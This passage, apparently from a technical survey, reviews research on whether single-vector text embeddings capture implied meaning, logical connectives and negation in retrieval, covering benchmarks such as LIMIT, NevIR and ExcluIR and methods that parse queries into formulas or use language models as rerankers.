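| Implicit Hate Speech | Whether a text is hateful, in what way and towards whom | 27.5 | 59.6 | 67.1 (OpenAI-Large) |
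| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Whether a text is offensive or implies a prejudice | 59.2 | 80.7 | 85.4 (OpenAI-Large) |
| Political Bias | The political leaning of a news article | 34.5 | 41.6 | 71.5 (E5-Mistral) |
| Average of all seven | | 44.8 | 62.2 | 75.2 (GTE-Qwen) |

The 14 models averaged 70.4%, about eight points above a baseline that counts word pieces. Their gains over that baseline were much larger on MTEB's classification tasks, which Sun and colleagues use to measure surface meaning.

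They call the gains on implied meaning marginal, which fits the smaller models better than the large ones. The eight models built on BERT-style encoders beat the bag-of-tokens baseline by 2.6 to 7.6 points. The three built on large language models beat it by 11 to 13 points, and the best of them made about a third fewer errors than the baseline. On the political leaning of news articles, E5-Mistral led by 30 points.

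The averages also hide some odd results. On one presupposition task, nine of the 14 models scored exactly 85.2%, the score each would get by always giving the most common answer. On sarcasm, all eight BERT-style models scored worse than random guessing, which suggests that they relied on wording that pointed to the wrong label. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, the bag of tokens scored 86.0%, higher than OpenAI's larger model at 83.1%. Sun and colleagues conclude that embeddings do best where particular words or phrases tend to signal the implied meaning.

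The pilot is weak evidence about the cause. It compares finished models that differ in size, underlying language model and training data, so it can't show which of these matters. The models built on large language models scored higher, which suggests that they bring some grasp of implied meaning from their original training. Sun and colleagues suspect that contrastive training then removes some of it, but testing that would require comparing the same model before and after contrastive training. The scores may also overstate how well the models work as retrievers, because a classifier can pick out a faint signal in a few coordinates, while a cosine score uses all the coordinates and may hardly reflect that signal.

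### LIMIT without the capacity explanation

Stronger evidence against the capacity view comes from LIMIT, a test that Weller and colleagues built to show how embedding dimension limits retrieval. Freely adjusted vectors with 12 dimensions can solve the 46-person version, but the best of the six real models, with 4,096 dimensions, placed only 54.3% of the answers in its top two results.

S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, give a recipe for solving even the full collection in five dimensions, if precision is unlimited. Number the documents from 1 to 50,000 and give document $j$ the vector $(1, j, j^2, j^3, j^4)$. To retrieve documents $a$ and $b$, take this polynomial:

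$$G(x)=-\left((x-a)^2-\tfrac14\right)\left((x-b)^2-\tfrac14\right)$$

Multiplying out $G$ gives five coefficients, which form the query vector. Its dot product with document $j$ is $G(j)$. At $j=a$ the first bracket is $-\tfrac14$ and the second is positive, so the minus sign in front makes the score positive. The score is also positive at $b$. At every other whole number both brackets are positive, so the score is negative. Wang, Yin and colleagues prove a similar result in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* and conclude that a lack of exact geometric capacity cannot explain why LIMIT is hard.

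Such proofs are weak evidence about real encoders, though. The vectors in the recipe depend on a document's number, not its text, so no encoder could produce them for a new document.

A second construction by S and colleagues does use the text, and it makes a better case. It gives each thing a person might like its own random direction and represents a person by the sum of the directions for their 48 likes, scaled to length 1. The query "who likes quokkas" is the direction for quokkas. A person who likes them scores about $1/\sqrt{48}$, or 0.14. Everyone else scores around zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions that is 0.016, so the right people score about nine standard deviations above the average wrong one, and no wrong person among the 50,000 profiles should outscore them. In 1,024 dimensions the gap shrinks to 4.6 standard deviations and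 some wrong people score higher than right ones, but on the same assumptions roughly 95% of the right ones would still rank in the top 100.

S and colleagues tested the smallest Qwen3 Embedding model, which has 1,024 dimensions, and it put 2.7% of them there. Its vectors for different likes lie much closer together than random directions, which would be nearly at right angles. "Black tea" and "iced tea" are 33° apart, and even "feta cheese" and "wrestling" are only 62° apart. A profile that adds up 48 such vectors carries little information about any one of them. Replacing the likes with unrelated one-token nouns raised this model's Recall@10 only from 1.2% to 3.1%. The same change raised a late-interaction model's Recall@2 from 27% to 97%.

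### Training on more of the same

If encoders lack practice with such texts, training on similar ones should help. Weller and colleagues fine-tuned an embedding model on about 2,000 LIMIT-style examples whose likes differed from those in the test. Recall@10 on the test rose from near zero to 2.8% at best. Training on the test queries themselves raised it to 98.4% with 32 dimensions and 99.8% with 1,024. A text encoder with 32 dimensions can therefore store nearly all of LIMIT's answers, but training on examples with different likes did not teach the model to encode the likes in a profile.

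S and colleagues ran a similar experiment and got a much better result. They trained the small Qwen model on 848 queries about other likes, with 30 random negatives per query, and its Recall@10 on the test queries rose from 1.2% to 39.7%. They drew the opposite conclusion, blaming the original failure largely on unfamiliar data.

Their other figures make the gain look less impressive. Recall@50 reached 100% but Recall@2 was only 12.5%, so the model had learned to pick out the 46 people who are ever correct but was poor at telling them apart. Picking them out is easier than it sounds, because the other 49,954 profiles mention nothing that appears in the test queries. Ranking those 46 first, in random order, gives a Recall@2 of 4.3% and a Recall@10 of 21.7%. When S and colleagues trained a model on 800 of the original 1,000 queries and tested it on the remaining 200, its Recall@2 was 4.8% and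 its Recall@10 was 18.0%, no better than random order.

### Good query vectors that encoders miss

LIMIT is artificial, so Wikum and colleagues looked for the same gap in ordinary benchmarks. They compared trained encoders with the query vectors that their search had found. For a query with vector $x_q$, the search requires every relevant document $p$ to outscore every irrelevant document $n$:

$$x_q\cdot(x_p-x_n)\ge 1-\xi_{p,n},\qquad \xi_{p,n}\ge 0$$

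The slack $\xi_{p,n}$ allows a pair to miss the required gap at a cost. The method, a ranking support vector machine, looks for the vector that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|x_q\|^2+\alpha\sum_{p,n}\xi_{p,n}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how heavily violations count. If all the slack is zero, the vector ranks the documents perfectly. If some remains, the recall of the vector found is still a level that a single vector can reach, so the true ceiling is at least that high.

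They applied this to LIMIT, seven datasets from BEIR and twelve from BRIGHT, whose questions often share few keywords with the documents that help answer them. They fine-tuned the query side of three models, usually on 70% of the queries, and tested them on the rest. Two were single-vector models, DistilBERT with 768 dimensions and a Qwen3 Embedding model with 2,560, and the third was GTE-ModernColBERT, a late-interaction model. For each query, the model retrieved as many documents as there were relevant ones, so a perfect ranking scores 100%. In the table, the ceiling and the next three recall columns are for Qwen.

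| Dataset | Training queries | Ceiling, held-out queries | Before fine-tuning | After, training queries | After, held-out queries | Late interaction after fine-tuning, held-out queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMIT | 700 | 100% | 1.5% | 100% | 6.8% | 99.8% |
| BRIGHT, average of 12 | 53 to 135 each | 98.1% | 9.8% | 98.2% | 24.5% | 17.6% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 809 | 100% | 63.2% | 100% | 76.6% | 76.0% |
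| FiQA (financial questions) | 5,500 | 99.5% | 45.5% | 82.4% | 36.3% | 28.5% |
| Quora (duplicate questions) | 7,000 | 98.4% | 77.2% | 94.2% | 77.0% | 69.4% |

On LIMIT, Qwen got every training query right but did little better than chance on the held-out queries, although all 46 people had appeared in training. The smaller DistilBERT scored 4.5% on the held-out queries. On BRIGHT, fine-tuning more than doubled Qwen's recall on new queries, but recall was still far below the ceiling.

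A hundred examples is very little for learning to match questions to reasoning, so the BRIGHT result is not surprising. The FiQA result is harder to explain by a shortage of data, since training on 5,500 queries made the model worse on new ones. The training procedure may be partly to blame. Wikum and colleagues trained every model for 3,000 steps and reported the last version instead of the best one. They accept that their setup accounts for some of the gap and that other methods might produce better encoders.

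The ceiling also calls for caution, because the search for a query vector uses the answers and can exploit accidental features of the document vectors that are unrelated to the query's meaning. A high ceiling shows that the embedding space has room for these particular answer sets, but not that any general rule leads from the words of the queries to the query vectors the search finds.

The late-interaction model rose from 52.5% to 99.8% on LIMIT after training on the same 700 queries from which Qwen learned almost nothing transferable. Its scoring rule already matches individual word pieces, so it only had to learn which ones belong together. It did worse than Qwen on BRIGHT, where matching words seldom helps, though Qwen is also a much larger model. The scoring rule therefore partly determines what a system can learn from a given set of examples, an effect that neither the number of dimensions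 nor the training data explains.

### Why a simple encoder can be hard to learn

Wikum and colleagues also prove that a small, good query encoder can exist even when a broad class of training methods cannot find it. In their construction, a query is a random selection from $P$ keywords, and every document has a code of zeros and ones. A hidden rule turns the query into a code, and the relevant documents are those with the codes closest to the query's. Each digit of the query's code is 0 if the query contains an even number of certain keywords and 1 if it contains an odd number. If the first digit depends on "waterproof" and "insulated", a search for a waterproof insulated jacket contains both and gets a 0. Replacing "insulated" with "lightweight" leaves only one of them, so the digit becomes 1. Changing one word can therefore make documents in a quite different part of the collection relevant.

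A small neural network can compute any such rule, but it is hard to find out which rule produced the training data. The proof uses an exponentially large family of rules, any two of which agree on a random query no more often than chance. Averages over the training data are therefore nearly the same whichever rule produced it, and each average can eliminate only a few candidates. A learner that sees only averages needs exponentially many of them in $P$ to do noticeably better than guessing. Under certain conditions, this limit applies to ordinary neural-network training, because it adjusts a model using averages over batches of examples.

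The same problem is easy for a method that processes examples one by one, because about $2P$ examples give a system of equations that standard algebra solves quickly. Wikum and colleagues call their construction contrived, and it is a poor model of negation. Adding "not" to a query can also replace one answer set with another, but its rule is the same for every topic and far simpler than counting hidden keywords. The theorem shows that enough room in the vector space does not guarantee learnability, but it does not show that logical operators are among the hard cases.

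### What extra dimensions buy

The capacity view suggests that adding dimensions should keep paying off. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, measured this by training 13 encoders, with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, at dimensions from 32 up to 28,672. All of them learned from versions of MS MARCO. The measure was the contrastive loss on test queries, with one relevant passage against 256 random ones, so lower is better. It followed a simple formula in the number of dimensions $D$:

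$$L(D)=\frac{A}{D^{\alpha}}+\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the loss that remains however many dimensions one adds. For a BERT model with 41 million parameters, tested on web-search questions, the fitted values are $A=158.77$, $\alpha=1.48$ and $\delta=0.341$. The formula gives a loss of 1.28 at 32 dimensions, 0.38 at 256, 0.347 at 1,024 and 0.342 at 4,096, so nearly all the benefit comes before 1,024. Extra dimensions did not make up for a small encoder. A model with 29 million parameters and about 8,000 dimensions did worse than the 41-million-parameter model with 256 dimensions.

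Adding dimensions had less regular effects on tasks unlike the training data. It usually still helped with legal questions and with finding papers from a description, but some BERT models got worse as their vectors grew. Killingback and colleagues suggest that these models had copied a teacher model's scores too closely, since the encoders trained without a teacher did not get worse in this way.

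These results fit the view that current retrievers have enough dimensions for ordinary search. They are much weaker evidence about logic, because an encoder can tell one relevant passage from 256 random ones by topic alone. Killingback and colleagues also propose that extra dimensions mostly serve rare features of language, which hardly affect an average score. If exclusions and implied attitudes are among those features, a curve like this one would flatten whether or not the model handled them.

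### Examples that force a rule

Some training does carry over to new material. In another experiment, S and colleagues replaced LIMIT's one-item queries with queries of the form "who likes X and Y", drawn from 1.7 million possible pairs. They counted a person as relevant for liking either thing, so the labels taught "or" rather than "and". They then tested the small Qwen model on the version with one-token nouns, most of which had not appeared as likes in training. Fine-tuning on ordinary LIMIT queries had reduced the model's Recall@10 on this version from 3.1% to zero, but fine-tuning on the paired queries raised it to 32.8%. Memorising answers is a poor strategy with so many pairs, and the model seems to have learned something about how profiles and queries relate.

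But the model's Recall@100 on MS MARCO fell from 63.1% to 38.1% after training on single likes and to 22.8% after training on pairs. A late-interaction model trained on single likes lost only one point, from 83.0% to 82.0%. S and colleagues trained on LIMIT-style data alone, and mixing in ordinary queries might prevent much of the loss. Until someone shows that it does, the loss gives the capacity view some support, since a single vector may have trouble serving both kinds of query at once even if it can serve each separately.

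A shortage of dimensions is thus a poor explanation for the failures seen so far on short answer lists. It remains a serious one for very long lists and for queries that combine many conditions, which these experiments barely test. The experiments also support only a narrower version of the view that training is at fault. Ordinary training examples do let an encoder ignore logic and implication, but the encoder can merely memorise any examples that are added. Any claim that new training data have taught a model what "not" means therefore needs a test on topics and combinations absent from those data.

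## The case for handling logic outside the embedding

The rule for "not" is the same for every topic, and computers have applied it exactly for decades, so some researchers see no reason to teach it to an encoder by example. They would use similarity search only to find texts on the right topics and leave the logic to another component. If that works, it hardly matters whether encoders fail for lack of dimensions or lack of suitable training. A system that looks up each of LIMIT's likes separately and then combines the results needs only one query vector per like, 1,850 in total, however many questions people can form from those likes. Each lookup is also a short query on a single topic, the kind most common in encoders' training. However, this approach still depends on the individual lookups, which mostly fail on LIMIT.

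Before embeddings, early search systems handled logic through formal queries with "and", "or" and "not", as Krasakis, Yates and Kanoulas (2025) recall in *Constructing Set-Compositional and Negated Representations for First-Stage Ranking*. Users had to learn a query language and got back an unranked set of documents, so ranking methods such as BM25 replaced these systems. Language models can now write the formal query, and similarity scores can rank the results.

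### One score per condition

Faltings and colleagues first have Llama 3 70B, a language model, turn the user's question into a formula. The question about vitamin D becomes "vitamin D benefits" AND NOT "bone health". NOT applies before AND, and AND before OR, unless brackets change the order. The retriever then encodes each quoted term separately and computes its cosine with every document. If a document scores $x$ on one term and $y$ on another, simple arithmetic combines the two:

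$$x\ \text{AND}\ y = xy,\qquad x\ \text{OR}\ y = x+y,\qquad \text{NOT}\ x = 1-x$$

The formulas come from probability theory. If two independent events have probabilities $x$ and $y$, both happen with probability $xy$, at least one happens with probability at most $x+y$, and the first fails to happen with probability $1-x$.

In the toy space with axes for vitamin D, bone and immunity, "vitamin D" has the vector (1,0,0) and "bone" has the vector (0,1,0). The bone article scores 0.71 on both terms, so its combined score is 0.71 × (1 − 0.71) = 0.21. The immunity article scores 0.71 on vitamin D and 0 on bone, so its combined score is 0.71 × (1 − 0) = 0.71. The wanted article now scores more than three times as high as the unwanted one, instead of half as high.

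Faltings and colleagues tested all 32 forms of query that three terms allow, such as "A and B or not C". They used Llama to write up to six short documents for each query, some that matched it and some that broke one condition. They also used it to write 960 questions about each of four real collections, including NFCorpus, a set of medical articles. The table shows NDCG@10 by the number of exclusions in the query. The NFCorpus figures are for one embedding model, NV-Embed.

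| Test and method | No "not" | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, whole question as one vector | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Synthetic, one score per term | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| NFCorpus, whole question as one vector | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| NFCorpus, one score per term | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

On the synthetic queries with two or three exclusions, the ordinary method did worse than random ordering, which scores about 0.7 because there are so few documents. In another test on queries that contained only "and" or only "or", the advantage of separate scores grew with the number of terms, and it grew faster for "and", where only one document matched each query.

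The synthetic test gives little evidence of whether the method can tell "and" from "or", though. NV-Embed scored 0.97 when Faltings and colleagues used multiplication for "and", and the same when they used addition for both. On NFCorpus, the method lowered scores for questions without exclusions. Llama also wrote the questions, translated them into formulas and labelled the relevant documents, which may favour a method that depends on Llama's interpretation of a question.

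### Similarity scores are not probabilities

A cosine of 0.6 doesn't mean that a document has a 60% chance of meeting a condition, and unrelated texts often score well above zero. Suppose the bone article scores 0.75 on vitamin D and 0.55 on bone health, while the immunity article scores 0.60 and 0.45. Multiplying each vitamin D score by 1 minus the bone health score gives 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.34 for the bone article and 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 for the immunity article, so the unwanted bone article ranks first. The retriever scored it higher on bone health, but the gap was too small to outweigh its closer match on vitamin D.

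The result can also depend on how the language model writes the formula. "Not (A or B)" means the same as "not A and not B", but the first gives $1-x-y$ and the second $(1-x)(1-y)$. When both scores are 0.6, these equal −0.2 and 0.16. If the negative score is then multiplied by the score for a third condition, documents that match that condition better get lower totals.

One remedy is to calibrate the scores by converting them into something closer to probabilities. Faltings and colleagues had Llama write 20 matching and 20 non-matching documents for each term, then fitted an S-shaped curve to the documents' scores. This raised the synthetic results by at most 0.01, though those results had little room to improve. They found no simple method for general use, and a live system doesn't have labelled documents for every term a user might type.

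Another remedy is to ignore the scores and use only the ranks. *When Should Queries Be Decomposed?* (2026) compares adding scores with reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a document the total

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{k+\mathrm{rank}_i}$$

where $\mathrm{rank}_i$ is its position in the results for condition $i$ and $k$ is a constant. With $k=60$, a document ranked 10th for two conditions gets 0.029 and beats one ranked 1st and 100th, which gets 0.023. But a document ranked 1st and 1,000th still narrowly beats one ranked 60th for both, so the formula doesn't strictly enforce "and". It also has no way to express "not".

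*NSFL* (2026) keeps the scores but checks them against each other. For "A or B", it scores the document against A, B, a phrase that combines both, and the whole question, and it normally takes the highest of the four scores. If the combined phrase scores lower than A and B do separately, the method treats the document as irrelevant and takes the lower of the scores for the combined phrase and the whole question. This is meant to stop a document that matches neither condition from ranking high because it happens to resemble one of them.

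### Asking a language model about each condition

A system can also get its probabilities from a model that reads the document. *OrLog* (Hoveyda, Piepenbrock and colleagues, 2026) does this with a neuro-symbolic method, which combines a neural network with explicit rules. An ordinary retriever first collects 20 candidates. A language model then splits the query into simple statements and a formula that connects them. For "museums in Paris or Amsterdam but not art museums", the statements are that the candidate is a museum, is in Paris, is in Amsterdam and is an art museum.

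Next, a language model receives a candidate's Wikipedia description and one statement, with the question whether the statement is true or false. It doesn't write an answer. The system reads off the scores $z$ that the model gives to "True" and "False" as the next word and converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\pi=\frac{e^{z_{\text{True}}}}{e^{z_{\text{True}}}+e^{z_{\text{False}}}}$$

If "True" scores two points above "False", $\pi$ is 0.88. ProbLog, a programming language for reasoning with probabilities, then adds up the probabilities of every combination of true and false statements that satisfies the formula. The system reorders the candidates by this total.

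Suppose a science museum in Amsterdam gets probabilities of 0.95 for being a museum, 0.02 for being in Paris, 0.97 for being in Amsterdam and 0.10 for being about art. The probability that it is in Paris or Amsterdam is 1 − 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.97, and the probability that it is not about art is 0.90, so its score is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.83. An art museum in Paris with probabilities of 0.98, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.95 scores only 0.05. Because ProbLog works with combinations of true and false statements, two formulas with the same meaning always give the same result.

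OrLog's calculation depends on the quality of the numbers the language model supplies. When the model was given a candidate's name but no description, those numbers were poor, and OrLog usually ranked candidates worse than a model that judged the whole query at once. With descriptions, OrLog put a correct answer first for 30.8% of the queries in QUEST, compared with 26.3% for the same model judging whole queries. It gained most on queries with "or". Hoveyda and colleagues found that models judging the whole query tended to treat "or" as "and", and so rejected candidates that met only one condition.

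### Set operations on word weights

OrLog applies the logic after the search, but Krasakis and colleagues build it into the query vector. They use SPLADE, a learned sparse retriever. Its vectors have one coordinate for each word piece in a fixed vocabulary, and most coordinates are zero. A neural network sets the values and can add related words that the text doesn't contain. Because each coordinate stands for a known word piece, a program can make edits to the query that would be difficult in a dense vector, whose coordinates are unlabelled.

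Subtracting one embedding from another can remove the topic of a search, such as one for birds of Colombia that do not live in Venezuela. In a simplified example, the vector for "birds of Colombia" has a weight of 1 for "birds", "fly", "Colombia" and "Andes", and the vector for "birds of Venezuela" has the same weights with "Venezuela" in place of "Colombia". Subtracting the second vector from the first leaves +1 for "Colombia" and −1 for "Venezuela". The weights for "birds", "fly" and "Andes" cancel out, so an article on Colombian coffee scores as high as one on a Colombian bird.

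Krasakis and colleagues avoid this by subtracting only words that are absent from the first vector, a method they call disentangled negation. The query keeps its four original words and gains a weight of −1 for "Venezuela". A document with all four words scores 4, and one that also mentions Venezuela scores 3. Ordinary SPLADE weights are never negative, so without this step the model can give an excluded word zero weight but can't penalise documents that contain it.

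For "or", the method takes the larger of the two weights for each word. "And" is harder, because a sum of weights can be high even when one condition has no match. Krasakis and colleagues therefore create artificial terms for pairs of words, such as "Colombia and Venezuela", which count only if a document has both. They keep only the five strongest terms per query to limit how many are added, but the document index still grows considerably.

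On QUEST's exclusion queries, disentangled negation scored 0.258 in NDCG@10, compared with 0.132 for the unedited query and 0.233 for a query that left out the excluded part. Most of the gain came from leaving the excluded part out of the query. The dataset supplied the conditions and operators, so these results don't include parsing errors.

### Queries without visible connectives

Parsing is easiest when a question spells out its logic. Human annotators accepted 85% to 87% of the parsed formulas in Faltings and colleagues' experiments, but Llama had written the questions from formulas, so they were full of phrases such as "excluding" and "that are not". Even an explicit "and" could be misread. One question asked for recent research topics "in the fields of neurology and oncology", and Llama's formula required documents about both fields, though the user would presumably accept either.

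A language model can also find conditions that a query states without connectives. "Some non-fantasy parody comedy books" contains neither "and" nor "not", but Hoveyda and colleagues' parser splits it into four conditions and negates one. In *Reason to Retrieve* (Zhong et al., 2025), a language model writes a short explanation of why the user is asking each part of a complex question. The retriever searches with each part and its explanation, and the system adds up the scores. Adding scores raises the rank of documents that address several parts, but it can't exclude any documents.

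Splitting a query can also destroy information. Faltings and colleagues warn against this in their prompt for Llama, using the example of a question about eating fresh oranges and the risk of pancreatic cancer. If the formula reduces the question to separate keywords such as "oranges" and "consumption", a document about eating figs and peeling oranges meets both conditions. They therefore ask for longer terms, such as "impact of fresh orange consumption on pancreatic cancer risk". This keeps the relation between the words, but the encoder still has to represent it. Similarly, "the tenant sued the landlord" has to stay a single condition, because splitting it would lose who sued whom. A query for stories with a certain moral may have no parts to split.

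### Rewriting the whole query

A language model can also rewrite a query in terms closer to the documents, instead of splitting it. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (Killingback and Zamani, 2025) tested this on eight tasks whose queries combine many requirements, such as matching a patient's history to clinical trials or identifying a half-remembered film. The language model Gemma 3 27B wrote three versions of each query: a direct answer, an invented document containing the answer, and a chain of reasoning with a draft answer. Nine retrievers, including BM25, then searched with the new text.

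Rewriting helped weak retrievers and hurt the strongest one. GTE Qwen2 7B had the highest average NDCG@10 on the original queries (0.346), and all three kinds of rewriting lowered both that score and its Recall@1000. Each of the other eight models matched or improved its NDCG@10 with at least one kind of rewriting, and weaker models generally gained more. Only the four weakest improved in Recall@1000. Killingback and Zamani suggest that a strong retriever already captures the related concepts, so the new text mostly adds noise and mistakes. Rewritten queries may also look less like those in the model's training data.

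A rewritten query is still embedded as a single vector, so the embedding still has to represent the logic. Faltings and colleagues used their own questions to compare rewriting the query with scoring each term separately. With a retriever based on Mistral, searching with a language model's reasoning text lowered the NFCorpus score from 0.54 to 0.48, while separate scores raised it to 0.67. With OpenAI's smaller embedding model, though, the reasoning text did slightly better than separate scores on three of the four collections.

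### Letting a language model judge relevance

A language model can also act as a reranker and judge each document against the whole query. This requires no formula, and the model can consider relations and implied meaning as well as logic. Benescu and de Jong (2026) tested this in *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, using web queries from TREC-DL 2019 and passages that human assessors had graded from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Several language models graded the same passages. The best of them produced rankings as good as those from two embedding models, but not clearly better.

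When the two researchers then let GPT-5.1 reason before grading, its average grade rose from 1.03 to 1.23, while the assessors' average was 0.79. In 94 cases the model gave a 3 where the assessors had given a 0. Benescu and de Jong reviewed these cases and agreed with the model in 89. In one case, the assessors had marked a passage beginning "One slice of cheese instead of two" as irrelevant to a query about the difference between a McDouble and a double cheeseburger.

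NDCG is calculated as if the assessors' grades were correct, so a system that ranks this passage first loses points. Benescu and de Jong argue that such errors favour embeddings, because people also overlook relevant passages that don't resemble the query. The 94 passages had an average similarity of 0.44 to their queries, compared with 0.50 for passages that both the model and the assessors considered relevant. If so, scores based on the assessors' labels can't show that a model judges relevance better than the assessors do.

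The review shows that some labels are wrong, but it is weaker evidence that the model is better overall. Benescu and de Jong made the final judgments themselves, and only on cases where the model had graded the passage much higher than the assessors had. Some of their own judgments were lenient too. For example, when a query asked for an example of a monotonic function, they accepted a passage about a percentage that grew "monotonically" from one election to the next. They also never ranked passages with the reasoning version of the model. Their ranking test may have put language models at a disadvantage, because grading on a four-grade scale produces many ties, which cosine scores almost never do.

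### Extra model calls and missing documents

How much computation these methods need depends on how often the language model runs. Faltings and colleagues use one call to parse the question, and the retriever can then encode the terms in parallel. OrLog needs one model pass for each pair of condition and candidate, so three conditions and 20 candidates require 60 passes. Hoveyda and colleagues report that it uses about 90% fewer tokens per candidate than having a model reason about the whole query, but this counts only generated tokens, not the descriptions in the input. Another neuro-symbolic method, in *Logical Consistency is Vital* (2025), uses GPT-4o to translate every candidate document into formal logic.

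Language models are too expensive to judge more than a short list of candidates. Benescu and de Jong cite a price of \$1.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5.1. At 500 tokens per prompt, judging 100 candidates costs about 6 cents per query, and judging a collection of 8.8 million passages costs \$5,500. Like any reranker, a language model also can't recover documents that the search missed. In Hoveyda and colleagues' experiments, the better of two retrievers had no correct answer among its 20 candidates for 746 of 1,727 queries. Longer lists help, but even with 1,000 candidates, the strongest retriever in Killingback and Zamani's benchmark missed 19% of the relevant documents on average and 37% of the relevant clinical trials.

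Supporters of handling logic separately can reply that these failures come from the search rather than the logic. When Degenhart and colleagues included every correct document in the candidate list, OrLog and the best language model ranked the candidates almost perfectly. That test was easier than real use, because each list had only ten wrong documents, half of them from the bottom of BM25's ranking.

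The logic can also be applied earlier. Krasakis and colleagues search the whole collection with their edited vectors, and Faltings and colleagues score every document on every term. Large search engines, however, avoid scoring every document by using an index that returns only the nearest ones for each term. A document that meets three conditions moderately well may therefore be missing from all three lists. Exclusions can't produce a list of their own, because nearly every document in a collection is "not about bone health". They can only remove documents that another part of the query has found.

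## Do retrievers register negation and exclusion?

How well retrievers handle "not" on their own determines whether a search system needs a separate component to remove unwanted documents. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) was the first direct test of this in neural retrievers. In the test, a system must rank two documents that are almost identical except for a negation.

### Two documents and two queries

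The documents are paragraphs of about 115 words from a reading-comprehension dataset, for which people rewrote natural paragraphs to remove or shift a negation. In one pair, stainless steel replaced nickel in coins during the late 20th century everywhere except the United States and Canada in the first paragraph, and throughout the United States, Canada and the rest of the Americas in the second.

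For each paragraph, crowdworkers then wrote a query that the other paragraph could not answer. They asked "What countries did not replace nickel with iron alloys in the 20th century?" for the first paragraph and which countries did replace it for the second. They could not use any word that appeared in only one of the paragraphs, so word matching is little help in choosing between them.

A system gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right paragraph first for both queries. Random ordering is right half the time on each query, so it gets credit for 25% of pairs on average. If a retriever scores the two paragraphs 0.82 and 0.81 for the first query, and 0.80 and 0.79 for the second, it ranks the same paragraph first both times. Only one of those rankings is correct, so the retriever gets no credit for the pair.

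For a dense retriever with query vectors $q_1$ and $q_2$ and document vectors $d_1$ and $d_2$, success requires

$$q_1\cdot(d_1-d_2)>0\quad\text{and}\quad q_2\cdot(d_1-d_2)<0$$

The documents differ by only a handful of words, and that difference must favor one document for the first query and the other for the second. A retriever that misses the "not" in a query produces nearly the same vector for both queries, so it ranks the same document first each time. A system can therefore score far below 25% without systematically misinterpreting anything.

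In the original results, the types of system that compare the query with the document more closely generally scored higher. Rerankers scored between 22.4% and 50.6%, two versions of ColBERT scored 13.0% and 19.7%, and dense retrievers scored between 6.8% and 11.1%. Three people who each ranked a sample of ten pairs made no mistakes. In every example of ColBERT's word-by-word matches that Weller and colleagues inspected, no query word had a negation word as its best match, so the score did not include the vectors for negation words.

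Some dense retrievers changed their rankings when the query changed, but in the wrong direction. RocketQA ranked the documents in the wrong order for both queries in about 20% of pairs, and in the right order for both in less than 10%.

### Larger models and better training

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, confirmed these results and added newer models. The table shows a selection, including general language models that they prompted to put the two documents in order.

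| System | Type | Parameters | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Dense retriever | 219 million | 6.5% |
| multi-qa-mpnet | Dense retriever | 110 million | 11.1% |
| RepLlama | Dense retriever | 7 billion | 13.0% |
| GTE-Qwen2 | Dense retriever | 7 billion | 19.0% |
| Promptriever (Mistral version) | Dense retriever | 7 billion | 19.7% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Dense retriever | Not public | 22.6% |
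| GritLM | Dense retriever | 7 billion | 39.0% |
| ColBERTv1 | Late interaction | 110 million | 19.8% |
| RankLlama | Reranker | 7 billion | 31.6% |
| MonoT5-3B | Reranker | 2.85 billion | 50.6% |
| Jina Reranker v2 | Reranker | 278 million | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted language model | Not public | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | Prompted language model | Not public | 77.3% |

Dense retrievers built on large language models did better than the older ones, but only GritLM beat chance. Size alone does not explain its lead, because it scored twice as high as the version of Promptriever built on the same language model, Mistral 7B. GritLM was trained to generate text as well as embed it, which van den Elsen and colleagues suggest may have helped. Among the rerankers, Jina's model beat RankLlama by a wide margin with one twenty-fifth of the parameters.

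These comparisons suggest that training causes the failures. The dimension theorem does not explain them, since one dimension is enough to rank either of two documents first. But comparing finished models, as in Sun and colleagues' pilot study, can't show which part of the training matters, and the makers of several models have not published their training data.

o3-mini's lead over GPT-4o suggests that reasoning before answering helps, and much stronger models have come out since. The mistakes that remained were often hard ones. In one, a model had to work out whether an event was officially organised from a mention of "formal" or "informal" exhibitions.

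### Queries that exclude something

The documents in NevIR contradict each other about a fact. Exclusion queries don't depend on a contradiction. Someone searching for science-fiction films from 2019 besides *Avengers: Endgame* doesn't want an article about *Endgame*, even though it contradicts nothing. *ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests such queries using HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that each need two linked documents. ChatGPT wrote a query about both documents, then revised it to exclude information from one of them. Seventeen workers checked and corrected the 3,452 test queries.

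The main measure, Right Rank, is the share of queries for which the wanted document ranks above the unwanted one, so random ranking would score 50%. BM25 scored 53.5%. The results for neural retrievers depended heavily on their training data. GTR, a dense retriever, scored 57.4% after training on HotpotQA and 68.3% after training on Natural Questions. ColBERT scored 55.6% and 60.0%, respectively.

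Zhang and colleagues think Natural Questions helped because its queries are more varied and more of them contain exclusions. HotpotQA may also have done harm, because both linked documents count as relevant to a HotpotQA question. Training on it therefore rewards a model for retrieving together the kind of pair it must separate for an ExcluIR query.

More recent embedding models find the wanted document almost every time, but they usually return the unwanted one too. In *E-SENS*, Kim, Myung and Han (2026) searched ExcluIR's full collection of 90,406 documents with two OpenAI models and two sizes of Qwen3 Embedding. With every model, the wanted document was among the first five results for about 94% of queries. The unwanted document was also among the first five for 88% to 89% of queries with the OpenAI models and 73% to 74% with the Qwen models.

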